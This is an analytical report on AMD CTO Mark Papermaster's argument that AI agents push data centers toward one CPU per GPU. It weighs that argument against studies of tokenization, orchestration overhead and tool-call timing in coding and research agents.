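# Mark Papermaster's argument that agentic AI shifts data-center demand toward CPUs

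## What Papermaster said, and the terms needed to follow it

Mark Papermaster, the chief technology officer of the American chipmaker AMD, argued in July 2026 that AI agents are changing what data centers need to buy. Most accounts of the AI boom focus on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Papermaster also emphasized CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run operating systems, databases and ordinary programs. He said that agents use a great deal of both, and that this demand was what investors had noticed about AMD over the previous six months.

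Papermaster made the case on stage at the RAISE Summit, an AI industry conference in Paris, in a 20-minute interview with Karim Jalbout of Konstellation Advisory. The published transcript, Papermaster's *AI Compute* (2026), is dated 20 July, which must be the day the site posted it. The interview almost certainly took place on 9 July, because the summit ran on 8 and 9 July and Jalbout opened by remarking that only a few sessions remained. The Next Web's *AMD’s CTO*, a news report on the interview, said AMD's next product event was two weeks away. At that event, in San Francisco, AMD (2026) launched a new generation of both CPUs and GPUs.

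Papermaster is an engineer by training. According to RAISE Summit's *Mark Papermaster*, he joined AMD in 2011 after senior posts at IBM, Apple and Cisco, and led the development of Zen, the family of CPU designs that AMD still builds on.

### An agent fixes a bug

*The Agentic AI Era and the CPU Infrastructure That Will Power It*, a 2026 AMD white paper, gives the example of an engineer who hands a fault in a company's software to an agent. The example introduces nearly every term needed to follow the argument.

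An agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal over many steps and calls on other software. The program also includes a harness, ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, carries out its requests and returns the results. The harness first combines the engineer's description of the fault, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt, which it sends to a server that holds the model.

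The GPUs in that server do the model's arithmetic. Producing even one word of an answer requires multiplying very large grids of numbers, and GPUs suit this task because they do many operations in parallel. But GPUs do not run a computer by themselves, so a CPU in the same server, called the head node or host CPU, schedules their work and feeds them data. In AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), Dan McNamara, who leads the company's server business, says chatbots led to an arrangement of one head node for four to eight GPUs.

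The GPUs return text, which may contain a tool call, a request that other software do something. Here it might be a request for logs from the monitoring system. The model cannot fetch the logs itself, so the harness reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next tool call may be for recent code changes, and another for the company's internal documentation. Then the model writes a possible fix, the harness runs the tests, some of them fail, and the loop starts again. The text the model has to take into account at a given step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that context.

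All of this except the model's own arithmetic is ordinary computing that runs on CPUs. The harness can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a bad command cannot damage anything outside it. A server CPU can run many sandboxes at once because it has many cores, processing units that can each work on a different job. AMD's CPUs had up to 192 cores when the white paper appeared in May 2026, and the generation launched in July has up to 256.

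CPU cores matter more as the number of agents grows. In the white paper's example, the bug-fixing agent starts one sub-agent to study the failed tests, another to look for security problems and a third to plan the release. Something has to coordinate the model calls, tool calls and sub-agents, deciding what runs, when, and with what information. The industry calls this orchestration.

The CPU that runs the tests does not have to be near the GPUs. In slides from July 2026, AMD (2026) sorted its server chips by use and put the "host node" of a GPU server and the "sandboxes" of agent CPU servers in separate categories.

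### The argument in Papermaster's order

Jalbout opened by saying he regretted not having bought AMD shares six months earlier, and asked what investors had seen that he had missed. *AI Compute* records that Papermaster began his answer with the server CPU AMD released in 2017 and the steady gains in market share since then. He then cited the supercomputers with AMD chips that ranked first in the world in 2022 and 2024, and a year in which the company's AI revenue went from nothing to $5 billion. Turning to the last six months, he said agents had made AMD's CPUs more necessary than ever.

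In the same answer, Papermaster said AMD was "probably on a path" to lead the server market within a few months. He did not say whether he meant unit share, which is a company's share of the chips shipped, or revenue share, which is its share of the money buyers paid for them. A company that sells expensive chips can lead in revenue while trailing in units, so the forecast could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

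About five minutes in, Papermaster gave his technical reasoning. He said companies used to run their processes in series, with one team finishing its piece and passing it to the next, whether in engineering, on a factory floor or in accounting. With agents, a company can run many of those pieces at the same time. The complexity comes from workflows in which many agents run at once and create sub-agents for particular skills, while a single agent acting as somebody's assistant adds little.

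Papermaster then said that the CPU used to be "a head node, a controller for my GPU", which is why people came to associate AI with GPUs. But context windows have grown and prompts have become more complex, he said, and the CPU has to coordinate all of that. The jobs that agents carry out also need CPUs, because companies already ran those jobs on CPUs, particularly x86 ones. (x86 is the basic instruction set that AMD's and Intel's processors share. A program compiled for it will not run unchanged on a chip with a different instruction set, such as that of the British company Arm.) Data centers used to have one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, he said, but now "it's literally becoming one CPU to one GPU".

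An operator with 8,000 GPUs would own 1,000 CPUs at a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:8 and 8,000 at 1:1, though the ratio depends heavily on which CPUs one counts.

Hardly anyone would dispute that tests, log searches and database queries run on CPUs, but the step about longer contexts is weaker. A CPU has to assemble a long prompt and move it around, while the GPU does the computation when the model processes it. Longer contexts therefore mean more work for both chips, and Papermaster gave no reason to think that the CPU's part grows faster.

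He also placed "orchestration and reasoning" together on the CPU's side, which The Next Web reported as a layer that runs on the CPU before the heavy mathematics reaches the GPU. AMD's own white paper assigns reasoning to the GPU, and retrieval, coordination and running tools to the CPU. The white paper is right. In the bug example, the decision to look at the logs comes from the model, which runs on GPUs, and the harness only acts on it. Counting the model's reasoning as CPU work makes the case for CPUs look stronger than it is.

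His remark that "everything runs on x86 CPU" is also too strong. AMD's *Agentic AI Brings New Attention to CPUs in the AI Data Center* (March 2026) had claimed only that "the vast majority of enterprise workloads" run on x86. The difference matters commercially because agent workloads help AMD only to the extent that customers run them on its chips.

Papermaster said that, besides adding CPUs, the industry can make GPUs more efficient, and he repeatedly stressed the design of whole systems. He called this "feeding the beast," meaning that processors are only as useful as the network, memory and software that keep them supplied. Engineers therefore have to find and remove each bottleneck without creating a shortage elsewhere. AMD's CPU and GPU teams, once in separate divisions, now have to work together. The Next Web adds that AMD paid $4.9 billion for ZT Systems, a builder of large-scale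 data-center equipment, kept its designers and sold its factories to the manufacturer Sanmina. The product of this approach is Helios, a rack that holds 72 of AMD's GPUs and its server CPUs.

This part of the argument supports the part about CPUs because, as McNamara had said in AMD's May post, GPUs sit idle when a data center has too few CPUs. An operator might therefore buy more CPUs to keep costly GPUs busy, even where the CPUs' own work is modest. The right number of CPUs also depends on the rest of the system, so a 1:1 ratio need not be right for everybody.

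Papermaster had given a separate interview the day before, 8 July, to John Furrier of theCUBE, the video arm of the technology news company SiliconANGLE. The transcript, *Mark Papermaster, AMD* (2026), has more about systems and x86. He told Furrier that companies now look at whole processes instead of single tasks, so they need different kinds of processor working together across large clusters of racks, with data moving efficiently between CPU, GPU, network, memory and storage. Enterprises have run their software on x86 for decades, he said, and "They're not going to move that install base." This explains the x86 step in the argument he made on stage, because an agent that works for a company has to use the company's existing programs, and those run on x86 machines. That is plausible for old business software but less obviously true of a new sandbox, which an operator can set up on any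 CPU that runs the necessary tools.

SiliconANGLE also published a written account, *AMD targets system-level AI infrastructure optimization as agentic workloads reshape enterprise compute* (2026). It includes a disclosure that theCUBE was a paid media partner of the summit and that sponsors had no editorial control.

### Who said "four times"

While asking Papermaster a question in *AI Compute*, Jalbout mentioned a quote he had read somewhere about "four times more CPUs". Papermaster agreed that everyone was seeing the general trend, then gave his ratios without repeating the figure. The Next Web wrongly reported that Papermaster himself cited a figure of roughly four times the CPU work to run today's agents. Jalbout named no source, but he may have been thinking of the figure of fourfold growth in CPU demand that Arm's *The Agentic Inflection Point* attributes to its chief executive, Rene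 Haas, or the forecast in AMD's *Why Is Everyone Talking About CPUs and Agentic AI?* that the CPU market will roughly quadruple by 2030.

The correction matters because the figure could mean four times the work per task, four times as many chips or a market four times as large. A reader who takes it as a measurement by AMD's chief technology officer will also trust it more than they should.

The same article makes a smaller error about AMD's pace. According to The Next Web, AMD has kept up an annual cadence since its 2017 server CPU, but Papermaster claimed that cadence for GPUs. The CPU design, as he told Furrier in *Mark Papermaster, AMD*, is now in its sixth generation since 2017, which is slower than one generation a year.

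### AMD's stake in the argument

AMD had been making this case since at least March, and by July it was making it more boldly. Its first post in the series, dated 13 March, compares the CPU to a head coach and the GPUs to the athletes. The post gives no ratio, but it describes how CPUs in agent systems handle tool calls and requests to other programs while keeping the GPUs supplied.

By 7 May, McNamara had written in a post for AMD that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs was moving from between 1:4 and 1:8 toward 1:1, with more CPUs than GPUs in some cases. He also warned customers that they would need entirely new racks of CPU servers alongside the GPU racks, rather than a few more CPUs in each GPU server. Papermaster left this out on stage, and a listener could easily have pictured more head nodes. McNamara also raised AMD's forecast of total spending on server CPUs. The company had expected the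 market to grow 18% a year, but now expected growth of more than 35% a year and a market of over $120 billion by 2030.

In a Stack Overflow podcast published on 8 May, *AI giveth and AI taketh CPU* (2026), Papermaster discussed how agents use up computing power while speeding up AMD's chip design. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 20 May that Suresh Andani, an AMD vice president, had also made the ratio argument. Andani said that planning, coordination and tool calls are serial tasks and so favor the CPU. This is compatible with Papermaster's point about parallel workflows, because each agent takes its steps one after another while many agents run side by side. A CPU with many cores suits that pattern well.

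The May white paper makes an argument that Papermaster did not use in Paris, and it may be AMD's best argument that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs will change. As GPUs get faster, a model produces more text per second and so makes more tool calls per second, each of which creates work for a CPU. AMD wrote, "Faster accelerators do not replace CPU demand; they multiply it." If that is right, each new generation of GPUs raises the number of CPUs that a single GPU can keep busy. But the argument assumes that CPUs do not improve at the same rate, and AMD's own CPUs are also gaining cores and speed.

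All these statements come from AMD, so they do not corroborate one another. AMD sells both CPUs and GPUs and would gain from higher spending on either. The argument about agents suits it especially well because, as Jalbout said on stage, its core strength has always been the CPU. That strength would matter more if AI needed as many CPUs as GPUs.

AMD also has a reason to insist that customers will buy the extra CPUs in addition to their GPUs, not instead of them. Wccftech's *AMD's Lisa Su Pushes Back on GPU Cannibalization Fears* reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, has taken that position. She may be right, but a customer with a fixed budget cannot buy more of both.

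Papermaster may still be right despite this interest. As AMD's chief technology officer, he hears what large customers plan to build well before outsiders do, and misjudging it could damage his reputation. But on stage he offered no measurements of agents at work and no sales figures for CPUs. The closest he came to evidence was AMD's own experience. He said agents were cutting months from the time the company needs to bring a chip to market, and helping it add some features in weeks or days that once took many months. That is a reason to expect companies to use more agents, but it doesn't show how many CPUs each agent needs.

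### Five links

In his first answer Papermaster went from agents to AMD's share price in a few sentences. The argument that connects them has five links:

1. Agents create work for CPUs.
2. That work needs more capacity than data centers already have.
3. Operators respond by installing more CPUs for each GPU.
4. AMD sells many of those CPUs.
5. AMD's market value rises because of it.

Each link in the argument needs its own evidence, because one can hold while the next fails. Showing that agents create CPU work requires running them and measuring their CPU use, not just how long their tool calls take. A tool call that waits ten seconds for a web page hardly uses a core.

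Whether the work requires extra capacity depends on how busy the existing machines are. When Jalbout asked about energy, Papermaster replied that companies have racks of computers that "used to run at a fraction of capacity", and that agents will let them put those racks to better use. If so, some of the new work will go to CPUs that companies already own, and they won't need to buy more chips for it until the spare capacity runs out. This weakens Papermaster's own argument.

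Testing the claim about the ratio of CPUs to GPUs requires evidence of what operators install. Rising CPU sales alone would not establish it, because GPU sales might be rising just as fast and operators also buy CPUs for reasons unrelated to agents. For example, AMD's March post mentions a worldwide cycle of replacing old servers. Testing the link to AMD's sales also requires market share figures, since operators who want CPUs for agents can buy them from Intel or choose an Arm-based design.

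AMD's market value reflects what investors expect the whole company, including its GPU business, to earn in later years. In his answer to Jalbout, Papermaster gave investors several reasons to buy the shares before he mentioned agents.

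## What the CPU does when software coordinates agents

Agents create two kinds of work for CPUs. The first is coordination, which includes preparing the model's input, keeping the GPUs supplied and acting on the model's output. The second is running tools, such as the tests and log searches in the bug-fixing example. Papermaster's remarks about orchestration and longer contexts concern coordination, which needs less CPU capacity than he implied.

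### One turn of the loop

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has just fetched some logs and needs its model to choose the next step.

1. On a CPU, the harness adds the logs to the conversation so far and assembles the next prompt.
2. On the head node's CPU, the serving software (the program that runs the model for its users) splits the prompt into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model takes in as numbers.
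3. The same CPU checks how much of the prompt the model has already processed and schedules the request alongside other people's.
4. The GPU processes the new part of the prompt and keeps its intermediate results in memory.
5. The GPU writes the answer one token at a time. After every token or every few tokens, the head node's CPU decides which requests continue and launches the next round of GPU work.
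6. Back on the harness's CPU, software parses the answer, finds a tool call, checks that the agent has permission to make it, and starts the tool.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way, with the CPU handling routing, prompt construction and policy checks and the GPU running inference. In *AI Compute*, Papermaster counted reasoning as CPU work, but it is the GPU's part of steps 4 and 5. Andani made a similar slip when he listed planning among the tasks that favor CPUs, because an agent's plan is usually text generated by its model.

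AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* says every "orchestration decision" runs on the CPU, although some of those decisions, such as starting a sub-agent, can come from the model. The post also says agentic workloads require roughly four times as much CPU work as a traditional AI query. That figure includes tool calls and retrieval as well as coordination, and a traditional query uses so little CPU time that four times as much could still be modest.

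Agents use both CPUs and GPUs on every turn, so an agent that takes fifty turns makes fifty requests to a GPU. Small models are an exception because they can run on CPUs alone. Red Hat recommends this where privacy, cost or a poor internet connection rules out a GPU, but it still recommends GPUs for large models with many simultaneous users.

### Longer contexts

Papermaster explained his point about context windows only briefly, and data from coding agents adds detail to it. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of roughly 4,300 coding-agent sessions. The median request contained about 119,000 tokens that the model had already processed and only 875 new ones, and the model wrote 214 tokens in reply. The server keeps the GPU's earlier results, a technique called prefix caching, so the GPU can avoid processing most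 of the input again.

The CPU still normally splits the whole prompt into tokens on every turn, because it needs the tokens to look up the stored results. Splitting only the new text would be risky, since the characters on either side of the join between old and new text may belong in a single token.

Siavashi and colleagues measured the effect with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For a prompt of 130,000 tokens, splitting the text into tokens took 2% of the wait for the answer's first token when the cache was empty, and 67% when it held most of the prompt. So longer contexts can increase the CPU's share of the wait. But the share rose because the GPU had less to do, while the CPU did the same amount of work. The GPU still has to read the stored results for the entire context each time it writes a token, so long contexts still require a lot of GPU work.

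The CPU's part is small in absolute terms. A common tokenizer took 235 milliseconds to process a request of 121,000 tokens, and the researchers assumed 9.25 requests a second for each GPU in a busy hour. Multiplying these figures gives about two busy CPU cores per GPU.

Better software can reduce even the CPU capacity needed for tokenizing. With the default tokenizer, one front-end server could handle 18.5 such requests a second, enough for two GPUs. Gigatoken, a faster tokenizer that also runs on the CPU, raised this to 296, enough for 32 GPUs. The researchers' own tokenizer runs on the GPU and reached 518. An operator short of tokenizing capacity should probably change the tokenizer before buying more processors.

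With long contexts, the CPU also has to track which blocks of GPU memory hold which conversation, and it may have to move stored results to main memory or disk when a conversation is idle. This can require a lot of memory and bandwidth without keeping many cores busy.

### Ten sub-agents

Suppose the main agent splits the bug into ten questions and gives each to a sub-agent. The main agent's model writes ten requests, and the harness sets up ten conversations, each with its own instructions and permissions. All ten then go through the loop described above. The harness tracks which have finished, restarts any that fail, and adds their reports to the main agent's context.

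If ten sub-agents each take 20 turns, the CPUs have 200 turns to coordinate and the GPUs have 200 requests to answer. Running agents in parallel therefore increases demand for both chips, with no obvious reason for the ratio of CPUs to GPUs to change. This is a problem for Papermaster's argument, because he attributed the complexity that CPUs have to handle to the many agents in a workflow.

The ratio could still shift somewhat, because a GPU handles a batch of requests more efficiently than the same requests one at a time, whereas the CPU has to tokenize each prompt separately. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which tokenizing took up to about 80% of the time to the first token when the batches were large, the contexts were long and most of the text was already cached.

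Coordination also creates work for the GPU. In the sub-agent example, the main agent's model has to read ten reports and reconcile them. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "control-plane tax" of extra model calls, tool descriptions, raw tool results and safety checks. Much of this tax consists of tokens that a GPU must process, and it grows as a session gets longer. Some of what people call orchestration overhead therefore adds to demand for GPUs.

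### How heavy the coordination is

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, a September 2026 study of agents that answer questions, search the web and write code, Choi, Park and colleagues write that the orchestrator "in general does not create noticeable bottlenecks". They give this as their reason for studying the containers that run the tools, and did not measure the orchestrator separately. The remark is therefore better read as the judgment of researchers who know these systems well than as strong evidence against AMD's emphasis on orchestration.

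*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) reports similar results from running ten agent frameworks on 11 matched coding tasks. The model ran remotely, so the test server did all the other work. Hong divided each run's time into waiting for the model, running tools, and a remainder that covered building prompts, parsing answers and updating the agent's state. The remainder was a small but visible share of the time in two frameworks, CAMEL and CrewAI, and negligible in most of the others. Waiting for the model took between 47% and 78% of the time, and the server's CPU was almost idle during those waits.

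These are shares of time in coding tasks, and a framework for some other kind of work might do more between calls. Coordination would still be a small part of the total for a company with thousands of agents, because the tool calls and model calls would grow along with it.

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a November experiment that tested whether a better CPU makes agents faster. Because a model may act differently each time it attempts a task, the researchers recorded a Qwen3 coding model's responses on 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, and replayed them so that every run made the same tool calls. They used artificial delays in place of the GPU and subtracted those delays from the results.

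They ran the agents on the eight fastest cores of a desktop machine with an Intel Core i9-14900KS. The table gives the changes in the median time per task.

| Change to the CPU or memory | Agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One core to four | 1 | 1.03–1.05× |
| Core speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1 | 1.154× |
| Speed of shared cache and internal links from 1 to 4 GHz | 1 | at most 1.053× |
| Memory data rate doubled | 1 | within about 1% |
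| Core speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 8 | 1.341× |

Core speed mattered most, yet cores that ran 2.2 times as fast made a single agent only about 15% faster. If part of each task speeds up in proportion to core speed and the rest does not change, the results imply that the first part takes about a quarter of the time with one agent and a little under half with eight. Agents running together compete for cache and memory, and the median task took 13.4 seconds with eight agents on eight cores, compared with 11.1 seconds with one agent on one core.

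The timings combine the harness, the tokenizing and the tools, so coordination accounts for only part of these modest effects. They also come from one desktop chip, one model and one set of coding tasks. Adiletta and colleagues did not test a server CPU, which has many more cores and usually runs them more slowly. The replay also leaves out the CPU work that keeps a GPU running, which is where a shortage of CPU capacity does the most harm.

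### GPUs that wait for CPUs

Chung and colleagues measured that damage on servers with four or eight GPUs. They sent a steady load of long requests, limited the number of CPU cores the serving software could use, and timed the first token of a separate test request. With only one more core than GPUs, some requests timed out after 200 seconds. When requests were answered with both scarce and ample cores, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner with ample cores on the same GPUs.

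The GPUs did their arithmetic equally fast in both cases. They lost time because GPUs that share a model must repeatedly exchange results, and no exchange can finish until the slowest GPU is ready. If the CPU starts work on one of eight GPUs a millisecond late, the other seven sit idle for that millisecond. Models that activate only a few of their parts for each token slowed down more, because their GPU steps are shorter and leave the CPU less time to prepare the next one. This supports AMD's argument that faster GPUs need more from their CPUs.

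Other programs on the head node can cause the same trouble. In *Blink*, Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) ran a file-compression program on a server's CPU while its GPU served a model, and output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961. In a separate test, they reserved six cores for the serving software, which is Nvidia's stated minimum for each GPU, and interference still reduced output by about 16%. Operators therefore have good reason to run agents' tests and searches on separate CPU servers, as McNamara advised AMD's customers to do.

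Blink is a research system that moves scheduling from the CPU to the GPU and a programmable network card. It produced up to 2.1 times as many tokens per second as existing systems, even without interference. If operators adopt designs like it, head nodes could need fewer CPU cores.

Chung and colleagues conclude that, on today's systems, having fewer than four to eight CPU cores per GPU risks a measurable slowdown. Many GPU jobs have fewer than that, and in the 2024 records of two university computing clusters, some users had requested a single core for four or eight GPUs. These shortages arose mostly when several users shared a server and requested too few cores. They were rare for jobs that had a whole server to themselves. One large Amazon server with eight H100s provides 24 virtual CPUs per GPU, typically equivalent to 12 physical cores, which is above the four-to-eight range. Adding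 cores is also cheap, since 16 more virtual CPUs would raise that server's hourly price by about 1.5%.

At eight cores per GPU, a server with eight GPUs needs 64 cores, a third of one 192-core AMD CPU. Even if longer contexts and faster GPUs tripled the requirement, the server would still need only one such CPU for its eight GPUs. Coordination can justify larger CPUs in GPU servers and some spare capacity to keep expensive GPUs from sitting idle, but it explains very little of a move to one such CPU for every GPU. Most of that increase would have to come from the tools that agents run.

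## How much of an agent's time goes to tool calls

In measurements of running agents, tool calls take anywhere from 2% to about 90% of the time. The tasks, models and machines differ so much that both figures can be right. But even a 90% share would not show that agents need more CPUs, because a tool call can last for minutes while it waits for a web page, a person or another model. Demand for data-center CPUs depends on how many cores the tools keep busy and who owns those cores.

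### Kinds of tool call

The quickest tool calls read or edit a file and usually finish in a fraction of a second. The duration of other commands varies widely. Chang and colleagues found that in a single run of a coding agent, the slowest command, which installed a software package, took 171 times as long as the fastest, a simple text-processing command.

Compiling a program and running its tests can use a lot of CPU time. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 tasks that agents carried out in sandboxes, describes running tests as heavy on CPU and memory, and file browsing and version-control commands as light. Excluding the time needed to start the sandbox and the agent, tool calls took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another. The share on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 86%.

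How much work a search creates for the operator's machines depends on what the agent is searching. For a web search, the agent's machine sends a short request and waits while another company's computers do the searching. For a search of a private document collection, the operator's machines may have to compare the question with millions of stored passages, which can keep many cores busy for seconds.

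Database queries are often quick. *TVCACHE* (2026) reports that in training runs where models practiced with real tools, database queries took 7% of the time on average, compared with 43% for terminal commands.

An agent that controls a desktop takes a screenshot, clicks or types, waits for the program to respond and takes another screenshot. In the desktop application that Chang and colleagues tested, these steps took more than 70% of the running time.

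### The 90.6% figure

The best-known measurement is in *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025). The researchers ran five programs on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. In the paper's first version, they reported that tool processing on CPUs took up to 90.6% of total latency, the time between a request and its answer.

The 90.6% figure comes from a program that answers factual questions from a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. It searches the collection once, gives the model what it found, and returns the model's answer. The search took six to eight seconds, and the model took less than half a second.

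Raj and colleagues used exact search, which compares the question with every stored passage. Approximate search is faster because it skips most of the comparisons, but earlier research had found that exact search led to better answers. They ran the search on the CPU because the collection was too large for the GPU's memory. These choices are reasonable, but together they make the search about as slow as it could be, while the model writes very little. The program also follows a fixed sequence with a single search, so it is hardly an agent like the one in the bug-fixing example.

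A coding agent is a better test. In the first version, its commands took 44%, 65% and 79% of the time on three sets of programming problems. Two of the other programs relied on outside services. One waited about 1.5 seconds for each answer from Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator. The other, a chemistry assistant, spent 4 to 10 seconds finding and reading papers in online libraries. The phrase "tool processing on CPUs" includes these waits, although much of the work ran on outside computers or consisted of moving data across the internet.

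The latest version drops the 90.6% figure and gives a maximum of 88%, still for exact document search. The researchers now compare two systems, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. The coding agent's tools took 25% to 38% of the time on the first system and as much as 65% on the second. The CPUs also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the GPU's effect, but a faster GPU would be expected to increase the tools' share of the time because it shortens the model's part of the task.

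The same version has stronger but less noticed evidence for AMD's case. When the researchers doubled the number of coding tasks running at once from 64 to 128, the average command took 1.5 times as long on the Intel CPU and 1.9 times as long on Grace. Model calls slowed by only 18% on the Intel system and 6% on the Grace system. The systems finished only 15% to 18% more work per second, so the CPUs had become the constraint.

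More cores would have helped, but better scheduling also did. Raj and colleagues tested a web-search agent on the Grace system and lowered the limit on simultaneous requests from 256 to 64. Under heavy load, this change alone raised the system's output by a factor of 1.7.

Intel sells server CPUs, so it had an interest in the result. Wang works there, and Raj did the research during an internship at the company. This is no reason to doubt the timings, but the choice of programs deserves scrutiny, because researchers looking for CPU bottlenecks will naturally include programs that have them. Others have since used the results to argue for buying more CPUs. *The Great Rebalance*, an article from the market-research firm TrendForce, repeats a finding from the first version that CPUs used up to 44% of the energy spent on active work, and concludes that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs must change.

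### Longer tasks and slower models

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, May 2026) found that tools took a much smaller share of the time, between 2% and 29% across five sets of tasks. The model took the rest. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families instead of Anthropic's own, on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs and an Intel Xeon CPU.

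Tool calls took the smallest share of the agent's time, 2% to 4%, on a set of data-analysis problems, and up to 18% on software repairs and terminal tasks. The 29% figure came from questions for a general assistant, which often required the agent to fetch web pages. One of the researchers works at Intel, so researchers with ties to a CPU maker don't always report a high share.

Yuan and colleagues' results probably differ from Raj and colleagues' coding results largely because of how long the models took. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents long tasks, and in one test the Qwen model wrote about 30 tokens a second for each agent. If the model writes for twenty seconds in a turn, a two-second command is a small part of that turn.

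Even the 29% overstates the work for CPUs, because Yuan and colleagues count a sub-agent's whole run as part of the tool call that started it. On the general-assistant questions, the average sub-agent call lasted between 5 and 15 minutes, depending on the model. Sub-agents make their own model calls, so a good part of that "tool time" was spent on GPUs.

The CPU load also changes during a task. On the software-repair and data-analysis problems, several of the agents used 60% to 80% of their early tool calls to read and search. By the last quarter, they used almost all of their calls to edit files and run commands. A measurement that covers only the first few minutes would miss most of the heavier work.

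### What developers' logs show

Benchmark tasks come one at a time, but real users interrupt, change their minds and leave sessions open overnight. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions and contain 432,510 tool calls. Siavashi and colleagues took their figures on long contexts from the same sessions.

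The average tool call lasted 16.8 seconds, and tools took about 60% of the time users spent waiting for a response. These figures give only limited support to the view that tools have become the bottleneck, because calls of more than a minute made up 4% of the total but accounted for 85% of the tool time. In the Claude logs, 70% of calls finished in under a second and together took less than 1% of the tool time.

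The medians are quite different from the averages. Median model time per request was 29 seconds, and median tool time was 0.3 seconds. For most requests, users would not have noticed a faster CPU.

Some of the longest calls were not computing. They include questions to the user, which were timed until the user answered, and sub-agents, which spend much of their time on model calls.

In Codex, agents spent the most tool time on a tool they use mainly to check on commands they started earlier. It accounted for 315 of the 418 hours of tool time that have full timings in the logs. The logs record how long the agent waited but not what the processor was doing, so a command might have been compiling a large program on every available core or waiting for a job on another machine.

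Codex's ordinary command tool shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its calls took 98 hours in total from request to result, but the commands ran for only 34. The rest went to starting the shell, passing results back and, Zhu and colleagues suspect, waiting for someone to approve the commands.

The developers were also computer-systems researchers recording their own work. They may well run long experiments more often than programmers at an ordinary company, which would lengthen the average tool call.

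### The same agent with a different bottleneck

In an August 2026 study, Chang and colleagues tested ten applications. In five of them, tools and other non-model components took most of the time, or about as much as the model. The researchers then changed one condition at a time to see which part became the slowest. The table gives six of these comparisons. One involves embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning so that software can search by meaning.

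| What changed | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Claude Code with outside tools | Model up to 90% of the time on film, business and database questions; tools up to 84% on map, wiki and data-conversion requests |
| 8 to 96 CPU cores per sandbox | Codex on tasks with heavy code execution | Bottleneck moved from the sandbox to the model |
| Batch of 1 request to batch of 4 | Desktop control | Time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds; bottleneck moved from the desktop to the model |
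| Faster model to slower model for writing and summarizing | Research assistant | Model's share rose from 38% to 49%, overtaking embedding |
| One description of each web page to three | Browser control | Model's share rose from 47% to 62% |
| One machine to several, with ten requests at once | Document questions | Bottleneck moved from the document database to the network |

The core-count result supports AMD's argument most directly, because some tasks run faster with more cores, at least until the model becomes the slower part. The batch result counts against it, because batching uses the GPU more efficiently but makes each user wait longer for the model. A laboratory test with one agent and an otherwise idle GPU will therefore tend to overstate the tools' share of time on a busy service, unless the CPUs become congested too.

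Among the applications measured, an agent that carried out machine-learning research spent the largest share of its time on tool calls, at 90%. Those calls ran experiments in containers with their own GPUs, so that time reflects demand for GPUs rather than CPUs.

Intel's own experiments show how much the share of time spent on tool calls depends on the task. *Agentic AI Demands More Than GPUs* (Nenni, 2026), published on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, describes two of them. In one, a program looked for anomalies in companies' financial filings, retrieved related documents and searched the web for background. The CPU's steps took most of the time, and gathering the background alone took much longer than running the model. But that step relied on web searches, which mostly involve waiting.

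The other experiment is more persuasive. A GPU generated solutions to more than 2,000 programming tasks, and CPUs ran and checked them in sandboxes. The CPU stage took slightly longer than the GPU stage, even with many cores. Running and checking programs is real CPU work, and if the two stages overlap, the GPU will have to wait for a slower CPU stage. But Nenni doesn't give the times in seconds or the chip models, so it is hard to know how well the result would apply to another server. Intel's advice on how many cores to buy for each GPU draws on these experiments.

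### Waiting and computing

Hong distinguished computing from waiting by dividing CPU time by elapsed time. A command that keeps one core fully busy has a ratio of 1, and one that keeps four cores fully busy has a ratio of 4. If a command waits ten seconds for a web page and then computes for a tenth of a second, the ratio is about 0.01.

On Hong's coding tasks, nearly all the tool calls in four of the ten agent frameworks had ratios above 1, as did most calls in five others. CrewAI was the exception. A command that a coding agent runs in its own sandbox therefore usually keeps at least one core busy rather than just waiting. However, these calls were spread thinly over the run, and the result doesn't cover web searches or questions to users.

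A third possibility is queueing, since a tool may have to wait for a core. In *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, a post for Intel, Eibschitz Segal cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations. Processing and waiting on the CPU side rose from under 1% of latency with one request to as much as 15% with 32 at once, and most of the increase came from scheduling and queueing. Extra cores can shorten such queues if requests are waiting for cores, but new hardware will do little if the delay comes from a lock or a badly configured scheduler.

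Eibschitz Segal also writes that when an agent waits for a database or sandbox, "the GPU waits too." That is true if the GPU serves only one agent, but large services normally share GPUs among many users, so a GPU can process other requests in the meantime.

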